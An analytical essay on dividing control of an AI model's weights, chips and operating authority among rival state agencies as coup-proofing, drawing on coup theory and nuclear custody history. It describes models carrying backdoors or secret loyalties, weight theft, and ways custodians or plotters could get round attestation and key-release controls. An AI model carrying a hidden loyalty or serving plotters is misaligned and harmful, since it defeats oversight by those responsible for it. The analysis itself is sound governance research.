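# Dividing control of AI model weights, computing power and operating authority among rival state agencies

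## What would be divided, and why a ruler might divide it

An autocrat whose state runs an advanced AI model could divide control of it among agencies that distrust one another, so that none of them could use the model alone. This arrangement can be called split custody. In the simplest version, a security service holds the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A second agency operates the data centers that run the model. The army, or a firm the ruler has picked, gives the model its tasks and acts on the answers.

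The precedent comes from nuclear weapons. After the upheavals of the Cultural Revolution, China separated the custodians of its warheads from the forces that would fire them, as the political scientist Peter Feaver notes in the collection *Nuclear Weapons*. No government is publicly known to have adopted the full three-way scheme for AI, so evidence on whether it would protect a ruler from a coup, and what its drawbacks would be, has to come from related cases.

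### One request, three agencies

Suppose an army staff officer wants a list of the border units that will run short of fuel within two weeks. The figures are scattered across several thousand supply reports. The officer writes an instruction, attaches the reports and sends everything to the data center. The army must already have authorized the officer to use the model and decided which army databases the model may search.

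The agency that runs the data center must set aside a group of chips, power and cool them, and start the approved software. Its copy of the weights is encrypted, so the machines cannot run the model yet. The chips produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof of what software they are running, and the agency forwards it to the security service.

The security service compares the proof with its own record of what the software should be. If they match, it releases a key, which the chips use to decrypt the weights. The model then works through the reports and produces the list. (Running a trained model on an input is called inference.) The list goes back to the officer, but someone in the army still has to order the fuel trucks.

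Much of this arrangement already exists in a reference design that NVIDIA, the chip designer, publishes. The company that made the model keeps exclusive control of the weights, even while the model runs on a customer's premises, and a key-release service must verify the attestation before the model can start. That design has only two parties, because the customer both has the machines and controls which inputs enter and where the outputs go. The ruler would give those two roles to separate agencies.

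The security service would probably not approve each request. Once the decrypted weights are in the chips' memory, the model can keep answering requests until someone shuts it down. The service's veto is therefore strongest at start-up and much weaker afterwards, unless the designers make the permission expire.

### What each holder could do alone

A neural network consists of many simple, connected units. A weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The result is a file or series of files full of numbers, according to an OpenAI description that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect such files put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes.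 An unauthorized transfer of that size would be noticeable on a closely monitored network, though the files would still fit on a few disks.

A security service that holds the weights but no chips cannot run the model, but it needs little more to do so. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power for inference (running the model) and the model's architecture, or structural plan, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief might infer from them. Running a model also costs far less than training one. In figures from 2024, RAND estimated the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. A security service that quietly acquired a modest cluster could therefore run the model for its own headquarters without asking anybody, even if it could not run it for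 a whole army. Of the three positions, custody of the weights looks the most dangerous to the ruler, but it serves no purpose if an equally good model has open weights, which anyone may download.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines compute as specialized chips together with the data centers and electricity that run them. An agency that has only compute cannot read encrypted weights, and if the protections hold, it cannot read the army's questions either. But it can stop the work. *Security Model*, in which the AI company Cohere describes a protected service it sells, acknowledges that whoever operates the infrastructure still controls scheduling and can stop or restart the system. The operator can also observe the timing and size of messages and which model a user is calling. Cohere lists attacks that require deep physical access to the hardware among the service's limits,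 and the agency that owns the building is well placed to get that access. The agency could also load an open-weight model on its idle chips and have its own AI system, though perhaps an inferior one.

Operating authority is the right and practical ability to give a model tasks, connect it to tools and act on what it produces. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a classification in which weights are part of the model and a prompt is not, so the army can steer the model's behavior a good deal without access to the weights the security service holds. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to read the weights. If the other two agencies withdraw, however, the army has only the answers it has already received. Its soldiers could occupy the data center and seize the machines, but without the key they could not read the disks.

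### Training, which the scheme leaves unassigned

Dividing weights, compute and operation does not settle who trains the model. Training is a fourth function, and it fits badly with the other three. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers first pre-train a model on vast quantities of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Developers keep fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) after it enters service, to improve it and keep it up to date.

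At each of these stages, the people doing the work need the weights and a large block of compute at the same time, the combination that split custody is meant to prevent. If the ruler assigned training to the security service, it would need chips, while the data-center agency would need the weights. A firm or a fourth agency would have both until training ended, and someone would have to watch it. The trainers could also give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and the custodians would then be guarding a model that served someone other than the ruler.

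Fine-tuning does not always alter the original file. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes methods that train a small add-on, called an adapter, and attach it to a base model whose weights stay fixed. A custodian who checked only the base file could find it unchanged even though the adapter had changed the model's behavior.

Training also competes with daily use for computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that commercial laboratories cannot use the compute they give to safety research to serve customers or develop more advanced models. In the ruler's scheme, the trainers, the testers and the army would all want the same chips, and the data-center agency would have some say in who waited.

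### Why a ruler would want the split

Rulers stay in power with the help of armed subordinates, who can also remove them. Scholars call this the guardianship dilemma. If a government antagonizes its police, spies and soldiers too much, they may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers may also refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats these as real checks on governments and warns that AI could weaken them by automating the security apparatus. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that leaders who could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer need human supporters to seize power. Their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters. In an autocracy, the ruler is already one of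 these, and the others work for him or keep their positions only as long as he allows.

Advanced AI would therefore free the ruler from relying on some of his helpers but make him depend on whoever controls the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways someone might take over the AI systems that run a military, including political subversion, backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattacks. Split custody would hinder an insider who held only one part. It would do much less to stop a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor would pass through every check along with them.

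*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a more radical doubt. It argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because these states rely heavily on an unaccountable security apparatus and the technology will develop in ways that nobody can align or punish. If so, the ruler's main problem would be the model itself, and dividing control among his officials would not address it. All of these works argue from incentives and expected capabilities, without an actual AI-enabled coup to examine.

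Splitting control of AI would add to the methods rulers already use to prevent coups. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) defined the term as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup" and found the same elements in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria: relatives and co-religionists in the posts most critical to a coup, a second army beside the regular one, several security agencies that watch the military and each other, professional skill in the regular forces, and money to fund these measures. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in November 1970, was still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

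Custody is physical or technical possession of a thing, and it is distinct from the right to order its use. In April 1961, when French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle, a nuclear test device was in the Algerian desert. De Gaulle had authority over it, but in Pauly and Sagan's reading in *Nuclear Weapons*, whether the rebels got it depended on one officer on the spot, General Thiry, who considered their request and stayed loyal to Paris. An autocrat might likewise reserve every decision about an AI model to himself by decree and still depend on the technicians who keep the key. The political scientist Vipin Narang says in an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology that all nuclear states at some point cede the ability to use the weapons to subordinates, which amounts to delegation in practice, whoever has the formal authority.

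Feaver (*Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, 1992) named the always/never dilemma: a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise, but measures that serve one aim often damage the other. Pakistan's warheads, for example, are safer from thieves but more exposed to an enemy strike when they are kept in a guarded store, apart from their missiles. Mounting them on trucks and dispersing them makes them harder to strike but easier to steal. With AI, each check that could stop a plotter could also stall a legitimate order. The "always" requirement is also more demanding for AI than for a bomb, which a state hopes never to use, because an army that relies on a model will want it available at all hours.

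### The price, and the evidence for it

A ruler would have to weigh three drawbacks against whatever protection the split gives. One is that the custodians may be disloyal or collude. The security service and the data-center agency together have everything needed to run the model, so a pact between their chiefs would undo the arrangement without the army's knowledge.

Dividing control can also make the AI less useful. Quinlivan judged that the politicized armies of Iraq and Syria could not realize their military potential as long as their leaders kept diverting resources to protect the regime. A divided AI system would similarly be slow to update, go down whenever the key service failed, and be cut off from the tools and data that make it useful.

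The agencies may also obstruct one another for reasons unrelated to a coup. A data-center agency that wants a bigger budget can withhold computing power and claim it is doing maintenance, and a security service can take a month to approve a software patch. In Algeria in 1961, separate commanders were responsible for the region, the base and the nuclear test, and each had his own channel to Paris. Feaver lists this complexity as one cause of the confusion during the crisis.

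The size of these drawbacks is hard to estimate because every kind of evidence has gaps. Political theory can show which bargains among ruler and agencies would hold together if people followed their interests, but not how much real officials fear or trust one another. Nuclear history shows how real officials behaved, but secrecy limits the record. Feaver built his 1992 framework by deduction because reliable data on new nuclear states' command systems were scarce. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Narang wrote that in most cases analysts still simply infer those systems from a state's broader nuclear strategy. Historians have reconstructed only a few crises, and they disagree about how close some of them came to disaster.

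Statistical studies of coups cover many more cases in less detail, and their results on coup-proofing are mixed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, with data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became rarer over the period and that sophisticated coup-proofing helped rulers delay them, but that the underlying risk stayed high. Such studies count armies and guard forces, and no data set yet includes a regime that divided control of an AI model.

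Engineering tests can establish whether a lock on the weights resists a given attack, but not whether the colonel with the key will hand it over. Model audits sometimes find a disposition that someone has planted, but an audit that finds nothing does not prove the model clean. OpenAI's partnerships with other countries show that control of the parts can be separated, since OpenAI states that nobody gains access to its models without its direct approval. But OpenAI deals with its partners through contracts and under US government oversight, and none of those partners is trying to stop its own generals from using the model to seize the state.

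## What coup-proofing theory predicts when a capability needs several agencies

Most dictators who lose office unconstitutionally lose it to people who worked for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Svolik established how 303 of the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office this way between 1946 and 2008 fell. Insiders (members of the inner circle, the government or the security forces) removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. A ruler who worries that someone will turn an AI model against him therefore has good reason to guard first against his own agencies.

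In the guardianship dilemma, a dictator cannot do without his soldiers. Dictators rarely have the resources to control a population alone, as Svolik argues, and once a ruler needs his soldiers to survive, they can ask for money, privileges and influence over policy. Some rulers have tried to escape this dependence. Tunisia's Ben Ali kept his army small and underequipped, and the Iraqi Baath party got rid of its military accomplices immediately after it came to power in 1968. But a ruler who faces a large, organized and possibly violent opposition has no one else to rely on. He and his soldiers cannot settle the matter by contract either, because a dictatorship has no independent authority to enforce one and violence ultimately decides disputes.

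An army can bring down a dictator by refusing to defend him. In December 1989 the Romanian army refused to go on using force against protesters, and within three days Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little motive to save the old ruler. The same reasoning implies that a ruler can't rely on the agency that runs the data centers in a crisis, since any new government would want its engineers. The security service would have more reason to defend him, because it would fear a new government whose supporters it had arrested.

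### When a general stays loyal

A small model in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) suggests that a ruler does not necessarily become less safe with every weapon he gives his army, although the dilemma seems to imply this. In the model, a ruler gives a general resources, and the general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards must defeat an outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion.

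The chance that a force of strength *x* beats one of strength *y* is *x*/(*x* + *y*). The general's strength *x* is his resources multiplied by his competence, the ruler's own guards have strength 1, and the outside threat has strength *T*. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, attempting a coup costs him *c*, and losing to anyone leaves him with nothing. He stays loyal when

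*b* · *x*/(*x* + *T*) ≥ [*x*/(*x* + 1)] · [*x*/(*x* + *T*)] − *c*

Suppose *x* is 4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. Against a threat of 4, loyalty is worth 0.25 to the general and a coup is worth 0.30, so he rebels. If the threat rises to 16, loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal. A general who seizes power must also fight the war, and if the war is serious enough, power is not worth seizing.

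If the ruler and his general both know how large the threat is, the ruler can always prevent a coup by choosing a privileged general and limiting his resources, though the army may then be too weak for its task. A coup becomes possible when only the general knows. A ruler who is fairly sure the threat is small gives the army enough to meet a small one. The army stays loyal, but it cannot cope if the threat is large. A ruler who is fairly sure the threat is large provides more, though he holds some back for fear of a coup, and he still faces one if the threat turns out to be small. AI could widen or narrow this gap in knowledge. If only the army used a model to analyse its intelligence reports, its advantage over the ruler would grow, but if the ruler received the same analysis, he would know nearly as much as his generals.

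McMahon and Slantchev assume that whatever helps the general against the enemy helps him equally against the ruler, though they concede that some weapons, such as submarines and fighter jets, are exceptions. Split custody can be understood as an attempt to make AI another exception. Suppose that AI supplies half of the general's strength, so that *x* is 4 with it and 2 without it, and that the other two agencies cut him off as soon as he rebels. Against a threat of 4, loyalty is still worth 0.25 to him, but a coup is now worth only 0.12, so he stays loyal. This makes the ruler safer without weakening the army, but only if the other agencies always cut off a rebel and never cut off a loyal general.

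### Whole forces and necessary parts

Counterbalancing and split custody are two ways to divide power among rivals. A ruler who counterbalances keeps, for example, an army and a presidential guard, each with its own commander, weapons and barracks. With AI, he would give each agency its own model, data center and operators. Under split custody, the agencies share one system, and each controls a part that the others need.

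Under counterbalancing, a ruler can send the army if the presidential guard refuses an order. Split custody instead gives every holder a veto, so the ruler cannot use the AI if the security service refuses to release the key. Counterbalancing, however, carries a risk of fighting between forces, since a guard that rebels may end up fighting the army in the capital. A security service that rebels with only encrypted files has no new weapon.

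Counterbalancing and split custody also stop coups by different means. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on state security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. The study found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist rather than by making it harder for the forces to coordinate. Split custody depends almost entirely on making coordination harder. It gives nobody a new reason or means to fight for the ruler, so evidence that counterbalancing works does not by itself show that split custody prevents coups.

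Its one advantage concerns people who do nothing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can take over a country. Soldiers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another. The plotters seize a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others have accepted the coup. Most of the army may prefer the old ruler, but no one dares to find out. Davidson thinks the same could happen with military AI if 10 percent of the systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing.

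Hesitation helps plotters under counterbalancing, but it can hinder them under split custody, because the model does not start while a custodian waits to see who wins before releasing the key. Once the model is running, a custodian who hesitates to stop it leaves the plotters with a working system. If the plotters rely on tanks instead of AI, a hesitant custodian may deprive the ruler of the AI he needs to find them.

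### What the split does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how much the ruler's risks depend on whether the agencies act independently. The figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose each of three agencies has a 5 percent chance each year of attempting to misuse the AI, and a 5 percent chance of failing to cooperate with any given lawful order, whether from disloyalty, incompetence or a broken machine. If one agency controls everything, the ruler faces those same risks.

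Now suppose that all three must take part and they act independently. Misuse requires all three to attempt it in the same year, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent. A lawful order succeeds only if all three cooperate, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 percent, so it fails 14.3 percent of the time. The ruler has cut the risk of misuse by a factor of 400 but nearly tripled the risk that a lawful order fails.

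Independence is a strong assumption. A lost war, unpaid salaries or rumors that the ruler is dying could make all three chiefs consider a coup in the same month. If the chance that they plot together is 2 percent a year, the total risk of misuse returns to about 2 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the joint plot. Making each agency more trustworthy would then hardly help.

| Arrangement | Misuse in a year | Failure of a lawful order |
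|---|---|---|
| One agency controls everything | 5% | 5% |
| All three agencies needed, acting independently | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| All three needed, with a 2% chance of a joint plot | about 2% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three enough, acting independently | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three parts, each with two independent holders | 0.093% | 0.75% |

Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of failure would hurt the ruler. With a 2 percent chance of a joint plot and one vital order a year, it is worthwhile only if misuse would hurt him more than about three times as much as a failed order. A ruler who expects to die in a coup may well accept that. With ten vital orders a year, the ratio rises to about 31, and the chance that at least one fails is 79 percent, against 40 percent with a single agency. An army that used the model every day would quickly notice the extra failures.

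The figures also make the split look safer than it is, because they assume that misuse requires all three agencies, when the security service and the data-center agency can carry it out without the army. If those two act independently, the chance that both attempt misuse in the same year is 0.25 percent, twenty times the figure for all three. The ruler still needs all three agencies to carry out a lawful military order.

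### Why two out of three is hard to arrange

Letting any two of the three agencies authorize use looks much better. Misuse then requires at least two agencies to attempt it, and a lawful order fails only if at least two refuse. If each agency independently has a 5 percent chance of attempting misuse and a 5 percent chance of refusing a lawful order, the probability of each outcome is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725 percent. Both risks are far below the 5 percent for a single agency, although any two chiefs can plot without the third.

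For a cryptographic key, this rule is easy to put into practice. The textbook *Cryptography* describes threshold schemes, in which a dealer divides a key among several participants so that any group of a chosen size can reconstruct it and no smaller group can. One method uses a straight line. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each participant receives one point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point is compatible with every possible height. (Real schemes do this with arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, so that a single point gives away nothing at all.)

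The textbook gives the example of Russian nuclear weapons, which according to a 1992 article in *Time* required the agreement of two of three parties: the president, the defense minister and the defense ministry. If that is accurate, the example is also a warning, because the minister and his own ministry are hardly independent of each other, and together they could have acted without the president.

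The method works because the shares of a key are interchangeable, which weights, chips and operating authority are not. Without chips, the army and the agency holding the weights could not run the model. The ruler could apply the two-of-three rule to the key that unlocks the weights so that no single custodian could block access, but a shutdown of the only data center would still stop the model.

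To extend the rule to the whole system, the ruler would have to duplicate the parts. One agency could hold weights and chips, another chips and operators, and a third operators and weights. Any two of them would then have everything, but the agency with weights and chips could run the model by itself, which is what the ruler wanted to prevent. He could instead appoint two independent holders for each part, making six agencies in all. In the same calculation, lawful orders would fail 0.75 percent of the time and misuse would fall to 0.093 percent. However, he would have to pay for a second set of data centers and guard against eight possible trios of agencies instead of one.

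### What a veto is worth

So far this section has treated each agency's cooperation or refusal as a matter of chance. Real officials would notice that their power to refuse is valuable and demand concessions for cooperating. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) describes how armies do this. When a regime faces mass and potentially violent opposition, only the army can defeat it, so the army demands more autonomy and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the ruler breaks the agreement. Both sides deliberately risk an actual intervention, although both would prefer to avoid one. Under split custody, an agency with no armed forces could bargain in the same way by leaving the chips idle as an urgent deadline approached.

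The Shapley value, a standard formula in game theory, gives a rough estimate of how much each agency could extract from the ruler. It credits each party with its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could come together. Suppose working AI is worth 100 to the regime, and the ruler and his agencies bargain over that sum in money, posts and favors. If one agency controls everything, it and the ruler get 50 each, since neither can do anything without the other. If three agencies each have a necessary part, they and the ruler get 25 each. If the ruler counterbalances, so that any one of three agencies can do the job with his consent, he gets 75 and each agency gets about 8. Compared with relying on one agency, the ruler gains bargaining power by giving several agencies complete, rival AI capabilities, but loses it by splitting a single capability into necessary parts.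 The formula leaves out force, which would matter a good deal to an army, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

Agencies can also take their reward without asking. *Preventive Repression* (2018) distinguishes two ways in which the security agencies that stop opponents from organizing exploit a ruler. They use political influence to increase their own share at his expense, and they engage in corruption. A custodian of AI could do both, for instance by insisting on a seat on the council that approves military operations and by quietly selling computing time.

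A ruler might still welcome an agency's veto, because it makes his promises believable. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) presents a version of a model by Roger Myerson in which a ruler needs help from two supporters and is tempted to pay only one. Suppose survival is worth 3 to him and each supporter requires 1.2. If he pays both, he survives and keeps 0.6. If he pays only one, and that supporter's help gives him a 70 percent chance of survival, he gets 0.9 on average. When neither supporter can see what the other receives, he therefore cheats, and supporters who foresee this will not help him in the first place. A council where they could compare their treatment would solve the problem, because they could abandon him together. But if he cannot survive without both, he cannot risk cheating either one, even in secret. An agency that controls a necessary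 part of the AI has the same assurance that he will keep his promises to it.

Someone also has to coordinate the agencies, which need a common timetable, an agreed version of the software, a procedure for disputes and a way to know that an order is genuine. If the ruler does this himself, the agencies must wait for him to resolve every problem. If he appoints a coordinator, he has another guardian to trust. If the coordinator, like each agency, has a 5 percent chance of failing to cooperate, lawful orders now fail 18.5 percent of the time. A disloyal coordinator would be worse. If he can forge the ruler's orders, he does not need to recruit anyone, because the agencies will obey him in good faith. With a 5 percent chance that he tries and an 85.7 percent chance that all three agencies comply, the yearly risk of misuse is 4.3 percent, nearly what it was before the ruler divided control. The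 agencies would need a way to verify orders directly with the ruler, who would have to be available to answer.

### Rivals who still have to cooperate

A ruler can reduce the danger of a joint plot by making the agencies distrust each other. He can recruit their chiefs from different regions or factions, reward them for reporting one another, and forbid direct contact between them. But this distrust may also keep the agencies from cooperating on routine work, such as installing a software update.

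If rivalry cuts the chance of a joint plot from 2 percent to 0.5 percent but raises each agency's chance of failing to cooperate from 5 to 10 percent, the risk of misuse is about 0.5 percent and lawful orders fail 27 percent of the time. If the chiefs instead get along well, so that each agency fails only 2 percent of the time but the chance of a joint plot is 4 percent, lawful orders fail 6 percent of the time and the ruler is scarcely safer than with one agency. The ruler wants chiefs who are hostile enough not to collude but cooperative enough to run a data center, and it is hard to change one without changing the other. He might keep the chiefs apart while their engineers work in the same rooms, but the engineers could then plot together.

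The distribution of power among the agencies also matters, and a ruler's instinct to keep them evenly matched may be wrong. Gehlbach and colleagues review a model by Daron Acemoglu and coauthors in which any group can eliminate the others if its members have more power in total. Nobody can commit to sparing his partners later, so a pact between two people of unequal power is unstable. The weaker one refuses to join because he knows the stronger would eliminate him. But three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can coexist. Any two could remove the third, but the weaker of the two won't take part because he would be eliminated next.

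If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins the group, he is stronger than any two of the others, but those three have a combined power of 12, so they can remove him and then form a stable trio. Acemoglu and his coauthors compare this case to the Soviet leaders who eliminated the security chief Lavrentii Beria after Stalin's death. If the fourth person is the ruler and the others are his three agencies, the agencies can govern without him because the balance of power among them stops them from destroying one another.

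If the agencies' powers are instead 2, 3 and 6, they still total 11 against the ruler's 10. But once he is gone, the strongest agency can eliminate the other two, which have only 5 between them. The two weaker agencies foresee this and stay with the ruler. In this model, he is safer with one agency that could eliminate the others than with three equal ones, provided that he is stronger than that agency.

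The coup-proofing model assumes that plotters' power adds up, which suits soldiers better than AI components, because weights and chips are nearly useless without each other. This probably makes the ruler less secure, since plotters who each hold a necessary part of the AI cannot easily discard one another after the coup. Each could withhold its part if the others broke their promises, so they would not have to rely on trust alone, as ordinary conspirators do.

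### Coups with few supporters

Forethought argues that AI could replace a plotter's human supporters. This argument extends the dependence Svolik describes to the officials who run the state and the workers who keep the economy going. A plotter would not have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

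Forethought argues that advanced AI could be dangerous even without robots if only a few people had access to it, because it could help them design weapons, plan, persuade and hack. If many groups had such help, they could still keep one another in check. Senior officials could demand unrestricted access on national security grounds, and as AI took over research, fewer employees would need access to the best models or know what those models could do.

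Split custody is a partial safeguard because no agency has exclusive access, and a commander who wants to replace his soldiers with AI must still persuade the people who hold the weights and the chips. But each agency can automate its own staff too. If it does, a coup may need the cooperation of only three chiefs and a few technicians, whereas a traditional coup had to win over or intimidate whole battalions.

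It also covers only AI that runs in the data center. An autonomous weapon that has to work without a radio link carries its own weights and chips, so whoever commands it has all three parts. For such weapons, Forethought suggests instead that different officers each command a small group, or that a large group be able to act together only after several people have approved its orders. The first safeguard resembles counterbalancing, and the second resembles split custody. For the companies that supply military AI, Forethought prefers rival wholes. There would be several independent providers, so that one with a secret loyalty in its systems could not use those systems to stage a coup.

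A more serious difficulty is that the custodians approve whether the model runs, not what it is used for. An army that wants to plan a coup can submit its questions along with its supply reports, and the encryption hides the questions from the other agencies. The army then needs only those agencies' ordinary cooperation, so with the earlier figures the yearly risk that it misuses the model is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 4.5 percent. Forethought acknowledges that a single session may not reveal such misuse, because plotting can look like legitimate work. It recommends that AI projects log activity and later review it together with the user's duties. In the ruler's scheme, such a reviewer would see the army's secrets and would be one more official the ruler had to trust.

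### When the plotter is the ruler

One danger of automated armies, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, is a self-coup, in which people already in political power use the AI to take more. Even in an autocracy, many rulers could gain from one. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can credibly threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, whose allies no longer can. One of his examples is Stalin, who was contested before the purges and established after them. A contested autocrat who could replace his allies' soldiers with obedient machines could quickly become an established one.

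Split custody does little to stop a ruler from turning on his allies, because the agencies exist to carry out his orders. In the worked example, an order from the ruler succeeds 85.7 percent of the time, whatever its purpose. An agency chief who realizes that he is the next target can withhold his agency's part of the capability. But the ruler can avoid alarming him by moving against one ally at a time, or can replace him with someone more compliant.

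Dividing control among agencies could restrain a ruler only if he could not replace their chiefs on his own. Svolik's account of China suggests that such a rule would hold when the ruler's allies could remove him for breaking it. Formal collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were each first among equals in an evenly balanced coalition, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, who had more charisma and a greater following than any contemporary. AI that replaced the allies' soldiers would weaken their threat to remove a ruler.

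Forethought would add outside checks, such as courts, legislators from every major party and independent auditors. It wrote its recommendations for democracies, though it notes that many of the principles apply more widely. An autocrat's allies have fewer outside checks to rely on, so they would do best to demand secure control of the separate parts of the capability while he still needs their support. He might agree, because supporters who can hurt him have more reason to believe his promises.

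## What nuclear custody cases show about separating warheads from delivery systems

Several states have given nuclear warheads to one organization and the missiles or aircraft to another, which provides some record of how officials behave under such a division. In most cases the division lasted until the armed forces wanted the weapons ready at short notice. China has kept warheads and missiles apart for most of its nuclear history, but even there the organization that holds the warheads is now part of the missile force.

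### American bombs in civilian hands

In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took custody of US atomic bombs while the military kept the bombers. President Truman refused to give the military the bombs in 1948, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine to the Air Force. Under President Eisenhower the transfers grew much larger, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. President Johnson gave them the rest in 1967.

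Changes in design had made civilian custody harder to maintain. In the early bombs the nuclear core was a separate capsule, which the commission could keep while the Air Force stored everything else. Later the weapons laboratories sealed the core inside the bomb, so civilians no longer had a separate part to keep. Narang notes in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019) that for much of the early Cold War, American bomber crews on airborne alert could physically drop their weapons. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Tactical weapons in Europe had few safeguards against unauthorized use until the 1960s, when the United States fitted them with coded locks.

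The American record is the fullest because the government has declassified much of it. It is good evidence of how the demand for readiness weakens separate custody. But no president of the period had much reason to fear a coup, so the record offers little evidence of how separate custody affects a disloyal general.

### The Soviet warhead handlers

The Soviet Union began with a similar division. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that for about a decade the nuclear industry stored the weapons as components, assembled them and would release them to the troops only when necessary. In 1958 a new body within the Ministry of Defense, the 12th Main Directorate, took over. The early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. If an order came, the directorate's crews would fetch the warheads from storage, move them to a designated point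 and mount them, a step called mating. At sea, however, a ship's crew had from the start taken custody of its nuclear weapons when they came aboard.

The Soviet Union ended separate custody of warheads for its long-range missiles in the second half of the 1960s, when it deployed missiles that could stand ready in underground silos. The directorate's specialists installed each warhead and then transferred the armed missile to its crew. The high command came to rely on its communications, rather than separate custody, to prevent unauthorized launches. Under the system it later built, the forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime until the national leadership sent a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for launch orders. The designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

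Analysts disagree about how far the KGB, the Soviet security service, was involved in warhead custody. Western writers during the Cold War often held that it had custody, which would have put a political police force between the army and the bomb, much as in the ruler's scheme for AI. Podvig lists the industry and then the Ministry of Defense as custodians, but not the KGB. If that is right, the custodians and the missile crews answered to the same minister for most of the period. Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary and relies largely on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, so this case can't be taken as proof that a security service makes a good custodian.

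In August 1991, coup plotters including the defense minister and the head of the KGB confined President Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including his link to the launch system. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, that system had terminals for the president, as supreme commander, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. With Gorbachev's terminal cut off, the remaining two belonged to a plotter and his subordinate.

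Outsiders know little about the rules that determined what the plotters could have done with them. According to a press account repeated in the textbook on cryptography, Russian practice allowed any two of the three to authorize a launch. If so, the military could have acted without the president. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a stricter rule, under which only the supreme commander could issue the preliminary command. The plotters would then have had to rely on the vice president, who had declared himself acting president, and on officers who accepted that he was. The same work describes a check on the president himself, which was that a first strike required someone to enter a "missile attack" signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defense minister. It also says, though, that there is almost no information about the Russian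 command system.

Separate warhead storage did not affect control of the Soviet silo missiles in 1991, because those missiles already carried their warheads. It is more troubling for a ruler that the heads of the KGB and the Ministry of Defense joined the same conspiracy, because these were the two institutions best able to check each other.

### China's mountain depot

Base 67, which stores and handles China's warheads, began in 1958 under the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. China founded its missile force in 1966, so for years separate organizations held the warheads and the missiles, and they shared a superior only at the top. In 1980 the base moved into the missile force, now called the Rocket Force. An outside rival therefore no longer holds the warheads, and an officer who commanded the whole force would have both warheads and missiles under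 his command.

China still keeps its warheads far from its missiles, and only the top leaders can order them joined. Cunningham (2019) reports in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* that the central depot lies in tunnels under a mountain in Shaanxi province. Warheads may leave it for the missile units only when the Central Military Commission and the Politburo raise the alert level. Specialist teams attached to those units probably take charge of the warheads on arrival. Narang adds that the depot supplies smaller storage sites, and that each increase in the alert level apparently needs the approval of the commission's chair, currently Xi Jinping.

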